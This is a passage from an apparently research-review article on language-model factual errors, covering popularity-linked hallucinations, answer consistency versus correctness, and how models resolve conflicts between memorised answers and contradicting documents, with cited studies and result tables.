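Association-driven errors are almost absent for obscure people but make up 29% of errors about the most popular ones. Even then, wrong answers are more often unrelated guesses. The threshold for calling an error association-driven is strict, though, because it is the average for right answers, and many right answers must themselves fall below it. Some of the errors about popular people that were counted as unrelated probably also draw on associations.

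Cheang and colleagues argue that association-driven errors could be a substantial part of the mistakes users see, because people mostly ask about well-known subjects. If 90% of questions concerned the most popular group of subjects and 10% the least popular, 24% of errors would be association-driven.

Association-driven errors are also steadier than unrelated ones. In a smaller test, Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and scored how well they agreed. Agreement separated right answers from unrelated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.62. Page views did no better than guessing on association-driven errors, at 0.48. Mallen and colleagues' rule of searching Wikipedia only for less popular subjects would therefore leave many of these errors uncorrected.

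Training a model to say that it doesn't know also worked less well for association-driven errors. After training on examples of unrelated errors, Llama 3 8B declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on association-driven errors, it declined only 33% of the new questions of that kind.

#### Associations that don't depend on fame

A model can also make steady errors about obscure people if something in the question points strongly to one answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* with 20,000 invented people whose surnames predicted their other details to a controlled degree, as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Every detection method got worse at spotting false answers as the link grew stronger. Models with up to a billion weights also declined fewer questions about people they had never seen,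 and larger ones were no better. Cheang and colleagues may have found few such errors among obscure people because a surname can suggest a birthplace but not a mother's full name or a birth date.

Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using questions from SimpleQA. They asked each question ten times and measured how often the names in the question and in the most common answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. If a person appears in 100 articles, a city in 50 and both together in 30, the overlap is 30 out of 120 articles, or 0.25. When the overlap was higher, the most common answer made up a larger share of the ten, and the models' stated confidence was also higher.

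A larger overlap should also make the answer more likely to be right, so this rise alone is weak evidence about errors. The detection results for the two smaller models are stronger evidence, because all the methods got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

#### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also give a steady wrong answer when it has stored the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, took trivia and search questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then asked them again in equivalent prompts, which sometimes led to errors. Depending on the model and setting, 9–43% of those errors were made with high certainty. To check whether the model held the right answers, they adjusted its internal numbers to push it towards correct answers. This fixed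 up to 22% of these errors, but less than 8% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

### Popular names among multiple-choice options

If familiarity can lead a model to a wrong answer, the model should also choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test more often when that option is famous. Abdallah and colleagues tested this by changing only the wrong options for each question. In one case the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, who has more page views.

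In one study, the probability that models gave to their chosen option, averaged over 22 open models, stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular that option was. Accuracy fell from 45% when the chosen option was obscure to 3% when it was very popular. Much of this fall comes from the test's design, because in several versions every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so choosing the most popular option is always a mistake.

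Comparing accuracy between versions of the same questions is a fairer test. These are results on 874 questions from MuSiQue, a set whose questions require several facts:

| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
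| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The small open models were right equally often in all three versions, regardless of how popular the wrong options were. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with no connection to the question can be easy to rule out. The two commercial models lost 6 to 7 points when the wrong options were more popular, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini lost 5.6. Popular wrong options therefore seem to mislead stronger models, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

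In another version, the right option was "None of the above". The models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The other two names shared the remaining 55%, an average of about 27% each, so the models avoided "None of the above" much more than they favoured the popular name.

### What thinking does to repeated errors

Models that think before they answer give steadier answers, including steadier wrong ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, showed this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without thinking. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in size or training can't explain the results. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question agree:

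*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the question and *n*ₐ is the number of those that are *a*. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them "judge" and two "lawyer", *C* is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

Thinking raised *C* in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. On one set of mathematics problems, *C* rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The models also got different questions wrong with and without thinking, so Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and *C* rose in the other nine.

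Thinking also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell by a factor of 2.7, from 37% to 14%, while *C* rose by a factor of only about 1.4, averaged over the ten comparisons. Thinking therefore probably reduced the total number of repeated errors, while making the remaining errors more likely to repeat. Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones well, though slightly less so with thinking on. For the smaller model, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on the mathematics set and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other sets.

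Althoubi used mathematics, science and general multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect on simple facts is unknown. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking made answers more consistent on Wikipedia facts.

### Steadiness and correctness as two measurements

Memory strength measures only how steadily a model gives an answer, so whether the answer is right has to be measured separately. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured both on 16 open models by varying the prompt, for example by shuffling the answer options. They sorted the results into steady right answers, steady wrong answers and answers that changed with the prompt.

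Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how steady their answers are. The chat versions of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B both got about 35% of the questions right on a medical test, but when the options were shuffled, Llama 2 changed its answer on about 60% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31%. Wrong answers were mostly steady on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but much less steady on the medical test.

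Detection methods respond to whether an answer is correct, but less reliably than to whether it is steady. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods on three question sets. The scores differed significantly between steady and changing answers in 11 of the 12 cases, and between right and wrong answers in 6. Their conclusion that the methods detect "consistency, not correctness" is a little too strong.

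Figures from Cheang and colleagues give a rough idea of how this affects the popularity gap. If right answers and association-driven errors were always steady, and unrelated errors always varied, 66% of answers about the most popular people would be steady, compared with 6% for the least popular. That gap of 60 points is 13 points wider than the 47-point gap in right answers, so steadiness would overstate the difference in knowledge, though it would still correctly show that the model knows more about popular people. A steady answer would be right about 80% of the time in both groups, so the subject's fame would not make it more trustworthy. In reality, some unrelated errors are steady and some association-driven errors vary.

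Comparing models by steadiness alone can be misleading. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts with how often they made known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones made more of these mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model made mistakes. A model with a better average memory-strength score could therefore know more, or it could repeat its errors more consistently.

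When a question set comes with accepted answers, as PopQA does, a researcher can report both the memory-strength score and the share of right answers from the same seven replies. The replies should be marked against those accepted answers, not by another model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too.

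## What a strongly held answer does when a document contradicts it

If the memory-strength score works as Li and colleagues intended, a model should keep its answer in the face of a contradicting document more often when it gave that answer to all seven wordings of the question than when its answers varied.

### One sentence against the model's own answer

For each question, Li and colleagues recorded the model's closed-book answer as a short statement, such as that season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes. For Natural Questions, they then had GPT-3.5 change the key detail, in this case to 15 episodes. For PopQA, they reused altered answers from Xie and colleagues. They dropped any question whose altered answer had appeared among the model's seven replies, so the altered answer contradicted all seven.

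GPT-3.5 also reworded the altered statement as a supporting sentence, which served as the document. The model under test received this sentence, the question and three options: its own answer, the altered answer and "Uncertain". Li and colleagues kept the document to one sentence because a model that ignores a long passage may just have failed to understand it.

The prompt instructed the model to choose "according to the given information". A model that keeps its own answer does not follow that instruction, even if its answer is true, so the test measures how firmly the model holds an answer, not how well it judges documents.

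### How often the models kept their answers

On both question sets, all six models kept their own answers more often when memory strength was higher. This is the main evidence that the score measures more than agreement between wordings. The table shows the share of questions on which each model kept its answer.

| Model | PopQA, one sentence | Natural Questions, one sentence | Same sentence three times | Three different wordings |
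|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% | 7.2% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.7% | 26.4% | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 3.3% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 50.0% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last two columns also use Natural Questions, where memory was stronger. Every model kept its answer more often there than on PopQA. GPT-4 kept half of its answers on Natural Questions, although Xie and colleagues had found that models nearly always accept a coherent document.

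Claude 3.5 almost never kept its own answer when a document contradicted it, but it chose "Uncertain" for 41.6% of Natural Questions items and 16.0% of PopQA items. It chose "Uncertain" more often when its memory was strong. A strongly held answer can therefore lead a model to choose neither its own answer nor the document's, and counting only the answers it kept would make Claude look as accepting of contradicting documents as Llama 2.

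The score predicts much less about differences between models. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six models but kept more of its answers than any except GPT-4. Claude 3.5 had strong memory but kept hardly any of its answers. How a developer trains a model to treat documents evidently affects whether it keeps its answers as much as the strength of its memory does.

The kind of answer matters too. ChatGPT's answers were steadier on dates than on people, yet when a document contradicted them, it kept only 9% of its date answers and 25% of its answers naming people. Among the date questions, the share it kept rose from 4.8% in the low-strength group to 10.1% in the high-strength group. Llama 2 7B's share rose from 0% to 2.5%, but that is only two or three answers out of 174.

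### Repeating and rewording the document

With three differently worded supporting sentences, the share of answers that GPT-4 kept fell from 50.0% to 11.3%. Repeating the same sentence three times produced most of that drop, cutting the share to 17.3%. For ChatGPT, repetition didn't lower the share at all, while rewording halved it. Three sentences of invented details, such as the title and release date of a season's first episode, were less persuasive, lowering GPT-4's share only from 48.8% to 39.9% on a slightly smaller set of questions.

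These tests gave models evidence for only one side. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) instead gave them a supporting and an opposing document, then added more evidence. Repetition still swayed the models, but less than when they had only their own knowledge to weigh against it.

### The order of the options

Li and colleagues always listed the model's own answer first in their main experiments. When they put the altered answer first, the share of PopQA answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 0.4% to 59.4%. This model strongly favours the second option, so the 0.4% is a very poor measure of how firmly it holds its answers.

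When its own answer came first, this model kept more answers on Natural Questions than on PopQA, as its memory strength would predict. When the altered answer came first, the order reversed, and it kept 22.3% on Natural Questions and 59.4% on PopQA.

Most of the other models also kept more answers in the new order, but the changes were smaller. On Natural Questions, the share of answers ChatGPT kept rose from 19.5% to 34.5%, while GPT-4's fell slightly, from 50.0% to 49.2%. In both orders, each model still tended to keep the answers it held more strongly. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but the percentages depend on the layout of the test. An average over both orders would be a better measure.

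### The same prediction from word probabilities

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the idea in *ClashEval* with a different measure of confidence and without giving the model a list of possible answers. They asked 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects, and recorded the average probability of the words in each closed-book answer. They then gave the model a document in which they had changed the correct value by varying amounts.

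The model adopted the document's answer less often when its own first answer was more probable. For each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability, the share of answers taken from the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Two measures with different weaknesses therefore lead to the same conclusion, at least for models from before mid-2024.

Besides the model's confidence, the size of the gap between its answer and the document's also affected which one it gave. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, when the right figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. On questions where GPT-4o was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

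Wu and colleagues also used the probabilities to choose between the closed-book answer and the one given with a document. They ranked each answer's probability among all answers of the same kind, and kept the closed-book answer if it ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected a correct document in favour of its own wrong answer 8.5% of the time, up from 2.1%.

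### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

A model may have seen a fact, such as the name of a country's prime minister, thousands of times in several incompatible versions. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested whether documents affect a model's answers about such facts differently from its answers about settled ones. They took settled and changing facts from PopQA and distinguished them by how many times people had edited each fact in Wikidata. They found disputed facts in controversial Wikipedia articles, where one editor had replaced a word and another had changed it back.

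Three models, each with 7 billion weights, answered every question first without a passage and then with one from Wikipedia. In some passages, the researchers had replaced the answer with a similar name. The table shows how often a model whose first answer differed from the passage switched to the passage's answer.

| Kind of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 78% | 71% | 61% |
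| Changing | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputed | 64% | 63% | 60% |

Settled facts were the easiest to override. This is surprising, because one might expect a model that has seen several versions of a fact to accept another more readily. It is also a problem for retrieval, because the facts that most need updating were the hardest to update.

Marjanović and colleagues also measured how far a passage shifted Llama 2's answers about the changing facts. The shift correlated at −0.27 with the number of edits, 0.10 with popularity and 0.003 with semantic entropy. Changeability, as measured by edits, therefore predicted the shift better than popularity did, although a statistical model combining these factors explained only 14% of the variation.

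The semantic entropy result is probably weak evidence against memory strength, even though memory strength also measures scatter. The paper's formula averages the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities without weighting each cluster by its probability. The average scores were between 10 and 19, whereas the entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.30, so the measure probably reflects how long and unusual the answers were more than how much they disagreed. The models also answered only 7–13% of the settled and changing questions correctly without a passage, so they may have held few answers firmly enough to resist a contradicting one.

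### Exposure and settledness as separate properties

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, published in May 2026, tested exposure and settledness together on five newer models, using PopQA questions. It measured exposure by page views and settledness by Wikidata edits. The two measures were uncorrelated (r = −0.002), and when the analysis included both, only page views predicted whether a model would keep its answer when a document contradicted it.

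This conflicts with *DYNAMICQA* less than it seems to. PopQA consists mostly of facts that never change, such as who directed a film. The May 2026 study also counted edits to a subject's whole entry, while Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. A film's entry can change every week without anyone touching the director's name. Exposure seems to matter more for settled facts, and changeability may matter more for facts that change, but no study here has used the same measure to compare exposure and changeability on both kinds of fact.

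The effect of popularity also depended on how the conflict arose. In one condition, the contradicting sentence came with the question. In another, the model answered first and received the sentence in a later turn, introduced as a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer for the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds of the subjects.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous |
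|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

For most of these models, fame made little difference until the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn. DeepSeek V3 often went on to give neither that answer nor the document's, which probably lowers its figures. Li and colleagues' test listed the model's own answer as an option, which may have had a similar effect to the earlier turn. That could explain why memory strength mattered in their test even with a single document.

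Page views don't show which of two obscure facts a model knows. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a follow-up on 200 PopQA questions in which eight model versions rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Among obscure subjects, page views did not correlate with the ratings (−0.005). The ratings were slightly higher when the model had answered correctly without a document (a correlation of 0.13), and they weakly predicted whether it would follow the document. A score for each question can therefore capture differences that popularity misses, which is the reason to measure memory strength. Nobody has yet compared the seven-wording score with page views on this task.

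High memory strength on a changing fact may mean only that the model repeats an old answer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model's weights contain both the old and the new version of a fact, and the model gives the outdated one by default. If it does so in all seven wordings, its memory strength is 0, the maximum.

### Memory against context in 31 open models

In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated an earlier experiment on 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3. They used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded whether the model answered Warsaw or London. They paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals, which gave 47,299 prompts. They also tested five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book.

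Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. This is partly because small models have memorised less. The smaller Pythia models, for example, never named the right author of a book even without a contradicting statement, so their acceptance of a wrong author is not evidence of how they handle conflict.

Only 17 of the 31 models showed the frequency effect, keeping the right capital more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. These models trained on 36 trillion tokens, which may have been enough to fix even rarely mentioned countries' capitals firmly in their weights. Alternatively, the general word counts used to estimate frequency may not match Qwen3's training text, which is not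 public. If the first explanation is right, popularity may stop predicting which answers in a given set a model will keep once it has trained on enough text, and researchers would need more obscure facts to see the effect.

Training after the main stage had no consistent effect. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral 3. The wording of the question mattered more. Changing the question-and-answer layout to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share by up to 95 points in one model. Because this measure of firmness depends so heavily on wording, it needs to be averaged over many prompts, just as Li and colleagues' test needs to be run with the options in both orders.

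### What has changed in newer models

Instructions now affect a model's answer more than the subject's popularity or the model's earlier commitment to an answer, at least in the commercial models of the May 2026 study. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models adopted its wrong answer every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. The open models followed this instruction much less reliably, with Llama 4 Maverick adopting the wrong answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. Popularity still helped under this instruction, as Claude's rate was 12% on obscure subjects and 0% on famous ones.

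Other tests show that recent models are still easy to mislead. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who did not develop the memory-strength score, gave models several worked examples of a false scientific rule, then a question on which the rule gives a wrong answer. Among replies that matched either the true answer or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 50%, because several consistent examples put more pressure on a model than one sentence does.

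More reasoning doesn't reliably help models resist misleading text. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), raising GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to medium effort lowered the success rate of one kind of misleading text from 39.6% to 36.1%, but raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from low to high effort increased it from 61.7% to 65.0%.

Conflict matters less when the task is to write up supplied data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared texts written from true and false data and found that false data lowered ratings by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. With a different AI judge, the drop was three to four times as large. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in documents that search systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document.

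### When a model should keep its answer

Whether a model should keep an answer that a document contradicts depends on the document's reliability as well, so even a perfect measure of memory strength isn't enough to decide. Suppose a model's steady answers are right 80% of the time and the documents are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds favour the document by 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or nearly 5 to 1, so the model should accept the document's answer. If only 60% of the documents are right, the odds favour the model by 0.40 × 0.80 to 0.60 × 0.20, or nearly 3 to 1, so it should keep its own answer, even though its memory strength is the same.

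Pham Van and Tran (2026) make this argument more generally in *Don't Pick a Winner* and prove that no fixed rule for trusting memory or documents can be best everywhere. They tested Qwen3.5-35B on questions it could answer correctly on its own. When given a wrong document and allowed to use its own knowledge, the model was right only 8.2% of the time. This rose to 67.0% when it first wrote notes, in six separate runs, on what it recalled about the facts in the document. Their system also counts how many of the six runs produce each note, assuming that recalled facts recur more consistently than guesses. The memory-strength score relies on the same assumption, but most of the improvement may come simply from writing the notes.

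The full system combines these notes with an estimate of how often the documents are right. When Pham Van and Tran gave it the true share of correct documents, it matched or beat every existing method they tested, whatever the mix of right and wrong documents. The advantage disappeared on questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer.
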